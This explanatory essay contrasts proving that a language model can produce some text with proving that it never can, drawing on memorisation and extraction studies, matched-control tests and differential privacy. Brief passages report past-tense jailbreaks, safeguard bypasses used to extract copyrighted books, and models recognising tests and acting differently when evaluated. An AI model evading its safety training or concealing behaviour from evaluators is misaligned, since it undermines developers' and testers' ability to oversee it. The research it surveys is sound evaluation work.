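# Why it is harder to prove that a text is not machine-generated, or that a model never produces some content, than to find one instance

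## What it takes to prove that something exists, and that nothing of the kind exists

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers adjust billions of numbers in it until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing, and people then use it to answer questions, draft essays and write code. Courts, schools and safety testers often need to know whether a model can produce certain content, such as a page of a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a weapon, or whether a machine rather than a person wrote a particular text. In both cases, a "yes" is usually much easier to establish than a "no".

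Suppose a novel's publisher asks a tester to show that a model can recite a particular paragraph from the book. The tester types in the paragraph's opening sentence, and within a minute the model has printed the rest word for word, which proves that it can. The model's developer then asks the same tester to show that a newer version will never recite the paragraph. The tester tries the opening sentence, the book's title, a request in French and ten thousand other approaches, and the paragraph never appears. The tester still hasn't shown what the developer wanted, because the next attempt might succeed.

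The publisher wanted proof of an existence claim, a claim that at least one case of something exists. One checked example, called a witness, proves such a claim. Here the witness is the prompt together with the output it produced, in a form that others can check. The developer wanted proof of a universal claim, a claim about every case in a class. In this case, the claim was that no prompt would make the model produce the paragraph in question. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but supporting examples prove it only if they cover every case.

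### One counterexample against any number of clean tests

The philosopher Karl Popper gave this asymmetry its best-known form in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935 in German, 1959 in English). Seeing white swans, however many, does not justify inferring that all swans are white, but one black swan is enough to deduce that the claim is false. The reverse is true of existence claims, which a single instance can prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none somewhere else.

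A counterexample fails if the observation behind it is mistaken. A supposed black swan might be a dirty white one, and students regularly get the "wrong" result in laboratory classes. Scientists check for such mistakes by repeating the observation. For a language model's output to be checked in the same way, the tester has to record it along with the model's exact version, the full prompt and the settings. The test must also not be trivial. Anyone can paste a whole paragraph into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but this shows nothing about what the model has memorised. For this reason *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires researchers to fix the model, the rule for choosing prompts, the rule for choosing words and the method of scoring before they look at any score.

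Programmers know this asymmetry from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

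### How many prompts there are

A language model has far more possible inputs than the multiplier did. It processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prompt is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Each choice changes the next set of probabilities. In an example from *Transformers and Large Language Models*, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "Darwin" becomes the most probable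 continuation once "Charles" has been added.

The generation probability of a sequence of tokens is the probability that a model produces it, given a certain prompt and sampling rule. It is the product of the token probabilities at each step. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the passage's generation probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so it appears roughly once in 200 runs. A tester who runs the right prompt twenty times still has about a 90% chance of never seeing the passage.

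Random sampling also complicates the claim that a model never produces some text. Under plain sampling, every token has a probability above zero, so the model can produce any text, even if the probability is too small to matter. A useful claim about what a model cannot produce must therefore specify a sampling rule or a probability threshold. Some sampling rules exclude improbable tokens. For example, top-k sampling with k = 40 draws only from the forty most probable tokens.

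With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ choices for each position in a prompt, so there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A machine that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10⁷³. Twenty tokens is about a sentence, and models accept prompts thousands of times as long.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, which the same machine would need more than 3,000 years to try. The tester also cannot assume that a model will respond the same way to similar phrasings. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this example to explain why testing before release cannot anticipate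 every failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much a clean result proves in red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur measures evidence by how far a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the question is whether any prompt can make the model produce a certain output. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, reproducing the output multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 100. If the output is rare, a clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged, because a model that could produce it would very probably have passed the test too.

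A clean result is better evidence about how often a model does something than about whether it ever does it, provided that the behavior is fairly common. In Kaur's calculation, finding no harmful output in 520 prompts raises the odds that the model does harm on 0.5% of prompts rather than 1% almost fourteenfold. If both rates are a thousand times lower, the same result raises the odds by about 0.25%.

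Testing more prompts does not help if the model behaves differently under test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this happens. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found internal signs that a model had recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. If a model does something in a test, that still proves it can do it under those conditions, but how often it does it may differ in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a test that finds covert deception in 5% of cases, below a limit of 10%. If the test setting suppresses the behaviour by twenty percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

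### A search that is too large, and a text that does not contain the answer

"This model never prints the paragraph" and "no machine wrote this essay" are hard to prove for different reasons, though they look like the same sort of claim and people often confuse them.

The question about the model has a definite answer. Once the tester has fixed a sampling rule and a threshold, either some prompt produces the paragraph or none does. The tester can always try another prompt, but the number of possible prompts is an obstacle. Faster computers, better search methods and examining the model's internals all help with this.

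A tester who has read every word of the essay may still not know whether a person or a model wrote it, because either could have produced the same text. For example, either could have written "The meeting has moved to Tuesday." *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) contrasts this problem with the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator questions unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing's interrogator can follow up an odd answer with another question, but someone who has only a finished essay must infer its origin from the text. Where human and machine writing overlap, the text doesn't contain enough information to settle its origin, however much computation is used, so the tester needs other evidence, such as drafts.

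The claim about the essay is also much broader than it sounds, because although it concerns a single text, it rules out every way a machine could have produced that text. Models differ, and as Schnell points out, the output of any one model depends on its version, the prompt, the operator's standing instructions, the sampling settings, any further training, the documents it retrieves, and later translation or revision. Even if the tester shows that a popular model would almost never write these sentences when asked plainly for an essay on the subject, the author could have used a different model, given the same one an outline and three pages of their own earlier prose, or reworded the result afterwards. Some models are private, so the tester cannot even list every model the author might have used. "No machine wrote this" is thus an open-ended negative, a claim that something is absent from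 a class too large or too vaguely bounded to check case by case.

The negative claim is vague partly because of the word "wrote". One person may draft an essay alone and have a model correct the grammar, while another may take a model's outline and write every sentence. The claim has no definite meaning until somebody decides which of these counts as machine writing.

Even if the tester gets a model to print the same essay today, that shows only that a machine could have written it, not that one did.

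### Three ways to prove a negative

Negatives can still be proved, despite the popular saying that they can't. The philosopher Steven Hales, in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), calls that saying flatly wrong. Logicians routinely prove negatives, including the law that no statement is both true and false, and proving any statement also proves that it is not false. *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?*, a section of a university logic course, gives the more ordinary example of "not all birds can fly", which one baby emu proves. Its example of a hard negative is that there is no life in the universe except on Earth. The difficulty depends on how much a claim covers and has little to do with the word "not". For example, "this model always refuses" is a positive sentence, but it is just as hard to prove as "this model never complies".

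Hales suspects that people who repeat the saying are really disappointed with induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, which gives no certainty about positive claims either. That seems right, but only one of the two requests to the tester depends on induction. The publisher's witness required none, while the developer's ten thousand clean attempts are no evidence about untried cases without it.

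A negative can be proved when there are few enough cases to check them all. On AskPhilosophers (2009), Peter Smith recalls Bertrand Russell's complaint that the young Ludwig Wittgenstein would not admit that there was no rhinoceros in the room, even after Russell had looked under all the desks. Russell was surely right, because a room has very few places where a rhinoceros could be hidden. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the programmer Hillel Wayne notes that testers can check a function on every date within 10,000 years of today and so prove it correct for all the dates that anyone cares about. With a language model, a tester can fix 5,000 prompts and a rule that always takes the most probable token, run them all, and prove that none of them yields the paragraph, but the proof covers only those prompts. Wayne also describes extending such a proof by showing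 that all the inputs in a group must behave alike and then testing one from each group. Differently worded prompts do not form such groups, as the past-tense trick shows.

An alibi can prove a negative without a search, because it establishes one positive fact that excludes the thing in question. If a suspect was in Lisbon on the night of a burglary in Oslo, nobody has to search Oslo to rule him out. A letter that has been in an archive since 1950 did not come from a language model, and a model cannot have memorised a paragraph written after its training ended. For recent texts, the alibi has to come from process evidence, a record of how someone wrote the text, such as logged keystrokes, drafts or supervised writing. Schnell warns that people can manipulate some of these records. Hales offers a related argument that unicorns never existed, because they would have left fossils and there are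 none. The argument is valid, but whether it proves its conclusion depends on whether the thing in question would really have left a trace.

The remaining way to prove absence is to derive it from how the system is built. Dijkstra took this lesson from the multiplier. Engineers who treat it as a sealed box can only sample its behaviour, but its internal structure can support a proof about every input. In another paper, *Structured programming*, Dijkstra concluded that a proof of a program's correctness should depend only on the program's text. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply similar reasoning to language models. A filter that compares every output with a fixed list of phrases and blocks any match enforces its ban exactly, and we can know this without trying any prompts. Amer, Kinczel and Long also prove that no filter can exactly enforce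 some bans that depend on what a text means or does.

Such a proof covers only what its specification describes. A filter that blocks the novel's paragraph word for word will pass the same paragraph with one comma moved. Wayne stresses that programmers prove conformance to a specification, not correctness as such. While checking the essay that makes this point, Wayne found that the specification in its worked example was wrong for a list of four items. Amer and colleagues therefore ask anyone who offers an assurance about a model to state precisely what it covers. The developer in the opening example could honestly promise that no output of the filtered system contains those exact words in that order, which is a narrower promise than "the model will never recite the paragraph".

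## Showing that a model has memorised a given text

The publisher's tester proved that a model could print a paragraph of the novel. In a copyright case, the publisher would usually also want to prove that the model has kept this part of the book from its training. Memorisation means that a model has encoded a particular training text, which makes the model more likely to generate that text than the text's predictability alone would explain. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised text.

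Testers usually start with a 100-token passage that they know or suspect is in the training data. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens and compare its output with the other 50. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most probable next token, so one run is enough to tell whether the passage matches.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to generate any text. The tester feeds in the whole passage, takes the probability of each of the last 50 tokens given the true text before it, and multiplies the 50 probabilities. This takes one pass through the model and gives the probability that it would generate those 50 tokens exactly, even if that is one in a trillion. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. Given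 the opening of the quotation, a version of Meta's Llama 1 had a 35% chance of producing the rest exactly, or about once in every three tries.

The tester then has to decide whether the match means memorisation. A good language model will complete "I look forward to hearing" with "from you" whether or not it has seen the letter. Longer matches are harder to explain this way. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Length alone doesn't prove memorisation, because a tester can make a model print a long text it has never seen.

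### Planted secrets and false witnesses

Researchers were comparing memorised text with similar unseen text before today's large language models existed. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added the single sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on the result. When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits.

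To measure memorisation, Carlini and colleagues planted random "canary" sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" and compared each one's probability with that of the same sentence containing other numbers. The planted number ranked first and was about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. They explained that the alternatives have to be similar for the comparison to mean anything, because any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the latter was in its training data.

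With a canary the comparison is close to perfect, because the number that went into the training data was chosen at random. Real texts such as novels aren't written that way, so testers need another baseline for them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* traces their attempts to find one. In 2021 Carlini and a larger group counted a string as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most probable continuation. Almost any string met this definition, because a user can ask the model to repeat it, so they allowed only short prompts. They still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" over and over. To remove these, they kept only outputs that were surprisingly probable given a smaller model's estimate or how far a file-compression program could shrink them. By 2023 Carlini and others were using the split-passage procedure, in which the prompt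 is the text that actually preceded the string.

Asking a model to repeat a passage is the clearest example of a test that can produce an exact match without memorisation, since the model can copy the passage from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data are public, by asking it to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 from after its training ended. The model copied 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the later ones. Without the later entries for comparison, a tester could have mistaken the roughly 2,100 matches from the training data for evidence of memorisation.

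Prompts can also give the text away in less obvious ways. One method from 2024 searches for an odd string of tokens that makes a model print a quotation, and counts the quotation as memorised if the string is shorter than the quotation. Its developers loosened the test of success slightly and got the method to work on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It worked equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The string for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

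Plaintiffs have been asking Cooper about a study that may have the same problem. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that commercial models, after some further training on novels, could reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. The researchers summarised each excerpt of a book at about half its length, asked the model 100 times to write the excerpt from the summary, and counted every run of five or more words in the outputs that appeared anywhere in the book. The outputs contained about 100 times as much text as the book. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions a cold kitchen, a kettle and two cups, and one of the outputs contains "two cups on the table". The model might have memorised that phrase or put it together from the summary and ordinary English. If the phrase occurred six times in the book, the metric would count all six as memorised.

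The researchers removed five-word stretches copied from the prompt, but that doesn't catch phrases reassembled from the prompt's words. They also didn't test books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% comes from memorisation. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine extraction, so the dispute is about the headline percentage.

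### Testing against matched controls

The missing experiment is a negative control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on text the model cannot have memorised. Any success on that text is a false alarm. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends such controls, and notes that memorisation researchers would rather miss a memorised text than wrongly claim that a text was memorised. Until recently, researchers mostly used controls as an informal check. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns them into a statistical test with a stated error rate.

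The test relies on matched controls, which are texts as similar as possible to the one under test but known not to have been in the training data. For Wikipedia entries from before the model's training cutoff, entries from just after it are natural controls. The controls should have the same format and length as the entries under test, and the tester must choose and score both in the same way.

Before looking at any scores, the tester fixes the procedure and picks an acceptable false-positive rate, which here is the share of unseen passages that the test would wrongly call memorised. The tester then scores N controls and the candidate passage, for example by generation probability, and computes

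p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

The tester claims memorisation only if p is no higher than the chosen rate. If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 3/100, which is low enough for a chosen rate of 5% but not 1%.

This works because a candidate that was not in the training data is just another passage of the same kind as the controls. If we rank all N + 1 passages by score, such a candidate is equally likely to land in any position, so it has a 1 in N + 1 chance of coming first and a 5 in N + 1 chance of being in the top five. This holds for any distribution of scores. Statisticians call a test based on this kind of ranking a conformal test.

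The same argument limits how low a false-positive rate the test can establish. A candidate that beats all N controls gets the lowest possible p, which is 1/(N + 1). With 99 controls, the test cannot certify a false-positive rate below 1%, and with 5,000 controls the limit is about 0.02%. Certifying a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 controls. These limits hold even if the candidate beats the best control by a factor of a billion, because 99 passages, for example, give very little evidence of how high the best of a million would score. Some related tests fit a bell curve to the scores and extrapolate beyond them, so the accuracy of their claimed error rates depends on how well the curve fits.

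The guarantee covers one candidate at a time and holds on average over the possible draws of controls. A tester who used a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 5,000 passages that the model had never seen should expect about five false claims. To keep the chance of even one false claim at 0.1% across all 5,000, the simplest correction would require about five million controls.

The controls must also be text that the model hasn't seen and that is as predictable as the candidate. If some of them were in the training data, they may score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses memorised passages but produces no extra false positives. If the controls are less predictable than the candidate, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many positives. Poor matching is therefore the more serious problem for anyone who relies on a positive result. Sometimes no close match exists. For a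 Sherlock Holmes story, a tester can't get new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle, so they would have to use other mysteries that the model hasn't seen, and should say so.

### Ten tokens against fifty

The researchers ran this test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has no training in following instructions. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 10 tokens, and then the next 50. They also computed generation probabilities, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

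| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that the model reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified false-positive floor for exact reproduction | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that bar, less the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For the short endings, the floor (the rate at which the model completes passages it has never seen) is about 24% of the apparent success rate. A tester who looked only at training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. The comparison doesn't show which matches were lucky. For the long endings, the model reproduced only one of the 5,000 later passages, and that passage turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The true floor is therefore lower than 0.04%.

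In the lower half of the table, the longer endings are reproduced less often but yield more evidence of memorisation. This is because many ten-token endings are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability close to one to stand out from the controls. Hardly any unseen 50-token ending has an appreciable probability, so even one in 100,000 is unusual. A tester who counts only exact reproductions will miss passages with probabilities that low.

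A date after the cutoff was weak proof that a passage was new. The researchers found older text in twelve of the 5,000 controls. When they removed these and applied the strictest false-positive rate the controls allowed, the share of training passages they could call memorised rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Whole books

An average of a few percent is weak evidence about any particular work, and copyright cases are about particular works. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the full text of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others had used for training. Starting at the beginning of a book, they took 100 tokens, computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 with the last 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping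 passages. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, then calculated how much of the book the extracted passages covered.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in Books3 on average, but nearly all of some famous books. Extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. For two models of similar size from other developers, coverage of *The Alchemist* was only about 4% and 6%. Even when the threshold for counting a passage as extractable was 1%, Llama's coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91%, compared with 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta.

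Coverage depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. With 50-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and with 800-token prompts nearly 80%. Because every prompt comes from the book itself, a high figure doesn't mean that someone without the book could get it out of the model. To test whether that was possible, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, keeping several of the most probable continuations at each step. The only other help they gave was to replace the model's end-of-text markers with chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This procedure involves no randomness, so others can repeat it.

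The researchers ran two kinds of negative control. The first used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It yielded only a few well-known quotations that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these from other sources. Such a match shows that a passage was somewhere in the training data, but showing that the developer used the book itself requires matches to much more of its text. The second control used four books published in 2025, which the Llama models could not have been trained on. In the one that the researchers describe in detail, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near the threshold.

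The bar of 0.1% was a cautious choice, and matched controls allow a lower one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* paired each of four older books with a recent one by the same author, such as *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. Overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers therefore set the bar at the highest score of any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations of older text, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, though much of that text is too improbable ever to appear in practice. They found effectively no memorisation of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although the book was in the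 training data.

Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal token probabilities, so testers have to work from the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 13 older books in August and September 2025. They gave the model a short piece of each book's opening, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more if that worked. The prompts contained no other text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

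The researchers aligned each output with the book and joined matching passages separated by only a few words. They then kept only blocks with at least 100 matching words, a much stricter minimum than the usual 37. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, these blocks covered 95.8% of the book for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The longest block, from Gemini, had 9,070 words. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking of how much each model had memorised.

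Because the matching rule was strict, GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, even though it wrote scenes with the right characters and plot in its own words. As a negative control, the researchers used a novel from July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and no model could continue even its opening. But no model could continue the opening of *The Duchess War* either, and that 2012 romance is in Books3. A failed attempt looks the same whether the model was not trained on a book or was trained on it but didn't retain it in a form that this procedure can extract.

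Cooper worked on both book studies and helped design the conformal test, so much of this evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers. But others can easily check the open-weight results if they have the same model, the same book and enough computing power.

### The monkey at the typewriter

A defendant might still object that none of this proves memorisation, because under plain sampling a model can produce any text. A monkey typing at random for long enough would eventually produce *Hamlet* without having memorised it.

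A model that samples its output could produce any passage by chance, so whether a match is evidence of memorisation depends on how many tries that would take. If we drew 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of getting a given passage would be one in 10²⁵⁰. But comparing a model with random draws overstates the evidence for memorisation, because a model that writes fluent English is far more likely to produce a sentence from a novel even without having memorised it. The fair comparison is with how often the same model reproduces similar prose it has not seen, which matched controls measure.

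In the open-weight study, Cooper and colleagues found no passage in the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* with a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. In *Harry Potter*, passages that the same model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the book. These passages are at least 500 trillion times as probable as those in the 2025 novel. If a tester made a thousand attempts at each of 60,000 unseen passages, all as improbable as those in the 2025 novel, the chance of even one accidental match would be below one in ten million.

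The objection does apply to short matches found in a large amount of text. If researchers generate 30,000 outputs for one book and count every five-word phrase that the outputs share with the book, some of the matches will be due to chance and ordinary English, and the researchers can't tell how many without a control.

Some researchers report that models can complete, word for word, passages that were never in their training data, such as parts of the US Constitution, and conclude that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* answers that these researchers did not exclude passages that had near-copies in the training data. A model trained on many copies of the Constitution with slightly different punctuation has, for this purpose, seen it. If someone did find long passages that a model completes without having seen anything close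 to them, those passages would belong among the controls, and every later claim of memorisation would have to meet a stricter standard.

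## Showing that a model has not memorised a text

If a passage fails the matched-control test, the tester makes no claim about it. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, this failure is not evidence against memorisation. The test limits only false positives, and another prompt, sampling rule or way of scoring might succeed on the same passage with the same model.

A failed extraction is probably some evidence that a model hasn't memorised a passage, but the tester can't say how much. If the tester knew that the procedure caught 90% of memorised passages, a miss would be decent evidence. Statisticians call this percentage the sensitivity of a test. To measure it, the tester would need a sample of memorised passages that includes the ones no known method can extract, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect such a sample from real books.

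Failing to extract a text from a commercial product is even harder to interpret. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that companies surround their models with filters and other controls, which can keep a memorised text from reaching the user. So the model may have memorised the text even if a tester extracts nothing.

### Memorised but out of reach

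Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) explain to a legal audience, in *The Files Are in the Computer*, that a model memorises text during training. When the model later prints the text, it does so because it has already memorised it. So a new extraction technique that succeeds where older ones failed reveals text that the model had already memorised.

Defendants have disputed this view. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing an article about taxi drivers almost word for word for several paragraphs. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had either told the model to recite or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the day's lead article is also on any toothpick, if you measure the toothpick's length exactly enough and translate the number into English. His objection applies to prompts that supply the text they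 are supposed to extract, but matched controls reveal these, because such prompts would produce articles published after the model was trained as easily as earlier ones.

The census of *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, shows how much memorised text a tester can miss. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* also reports how much of the book a user could realistically get out. If a passage has generation probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

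1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester needs about n = 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage that the model produces with probability p. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the tester can expect to find only passages with a probability of at least about 0.00003. These cover 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% if the tester also accepts copies with up to five tokens changed.

A tester who relied on sampling would therefore find about an eighth of the book and might report the rest as clean, although the model had memorised more than half of the rest too. A passage at this book's threshold, a probability of 10⁻²¹, would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Even at a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the book still qualifies, so the evidence for memorisation doesn't depend on passages that barely clear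 the original threshold.

For this reason, the researchers call a text "extractably memorised" only if it clears the threshold and a fixed procedure can produce it within a realistic number of queries. That number depends on the procedure. A search that keeps several likely continuations at each step can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. A developer who promises that a passage cannot be extracted should therefore state the method as well as the number of attempts.

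Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* comes closest to a negative result in the census. Only one of its passages scored above the threshold, and its overall scores resembled those of the newer Finder novel that served as the control. The researchers can conclude that the model predicts this book no better than an unseen one when prompted with the book's own text, but the finding doesn't cover other prompts.

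### A complete record of the training data

A model can memorise only what was in its training data. If a complete record of that data does not contain the text, the model has not memorised it, whatever prompts people think of later.

Searching a model's training data takes much less work than trying every possible prompt. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, but a computer can still search all of them.

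A developer may leave a novel's file out of the training data while reviews, quizzes and fan sites still supply many of its paragraphs, so the search has to cover more than the title or an exact copy. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore has the tester set a passage length and a tolerance, such as five changed tokens. A passage counts as absent only if no stretch of the data matches it within that tolerance. The Wikipedia controls showed that even texts dated after the cutoff need this search.

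The record must also include all the data from every stage of training, such as the example conversations that teach a model to follow instructions. Any training text written by another model belongs in the record too, because that model may have memorised the novel and repeated parts of it.

Outsiders then need a reason to believe the record. OLMo 2's training data are public, so anyone can repeat the search. A company that keeps its data secret could let an independent auditor search them, but the auditor would still need to know that the company trained on those data. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the data when training begins, which would reveal any later change to the files but not a file the company had left out from the start. Retraining the model from the record and comparing the results would be a stronger check, but very expensive, and small differences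 in hardware could make the comparison inexact.

Showing that a record is incomplete is much easier than showing that it is complete. If a tester extracts long passages of a book that the record doesn't contain, and matched controls rule out predictability as the explanation, the record is missing something. An auditor who tries this with a few hundred well-known books and finds nothing has some reason to trust the record, but no proof that it is complete.

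### A limit on the influence of one record

A developer who did train on the text can't use this alibi, but may still be able to prove that the text had little effect. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training record changes the outcome of training by much. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. Let M be the training procedure, which involves random choices, and let S be any set of possible finished models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

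Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee.

S could be the set of all models that print a secret in response to some prompt from a given list. If training without the secret would rarely produce such a model, then training with it rarely does either. The list can include prompts that nobody has tried, and the guarantee also covers attacks invented later. It therefore supports a negative claim without relying on a search.

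The usual way to obtain the guarantee is to limit each record's contribution and mask it with random noise. At every training step, the software separately computes how each record in the batch would change the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds the noise. Because no record can contribute more than the fixed amount, the noise hides whether any particular record was in the training data.

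Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, from scratch. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight model trained with such a guarantee at the time. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

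Suppose one of these sequences contains a secret nine-digit number. An attacker with a model trained without that sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number in one try. Since e² is about 7.4, the chance with VaultGemma is at most about 7.5 in a billion. This probability covers the random choices made during training as well as the attacker's luck, so it describes the training procedure and doesn't come from inspecting the finished model.

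The limit weakens quickly if the number appears in more than one sequence. To compare training on k copies with training on none, we have to apply the inequality k times, and e^ε becomes e^(kε). With VaultGemma's values, this gives the following limits for the nine-digit number:

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance of a correct guess that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 130 million |
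| 3 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 7 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| 11 or more | no limit |

These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far lower. But repetition is common in training data. Sinha and colleagues say that their sampling could include one document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Websites in the data may also have copied from each other. The guarantee is therefore strong for a private letter that appears once, but provides almost no assurance about a famous paragraph that appears on a thousand pages. A single copy of a long novel fills more than a hundred sequences, so the guarantee applies to each part separately, not to the whole novel.

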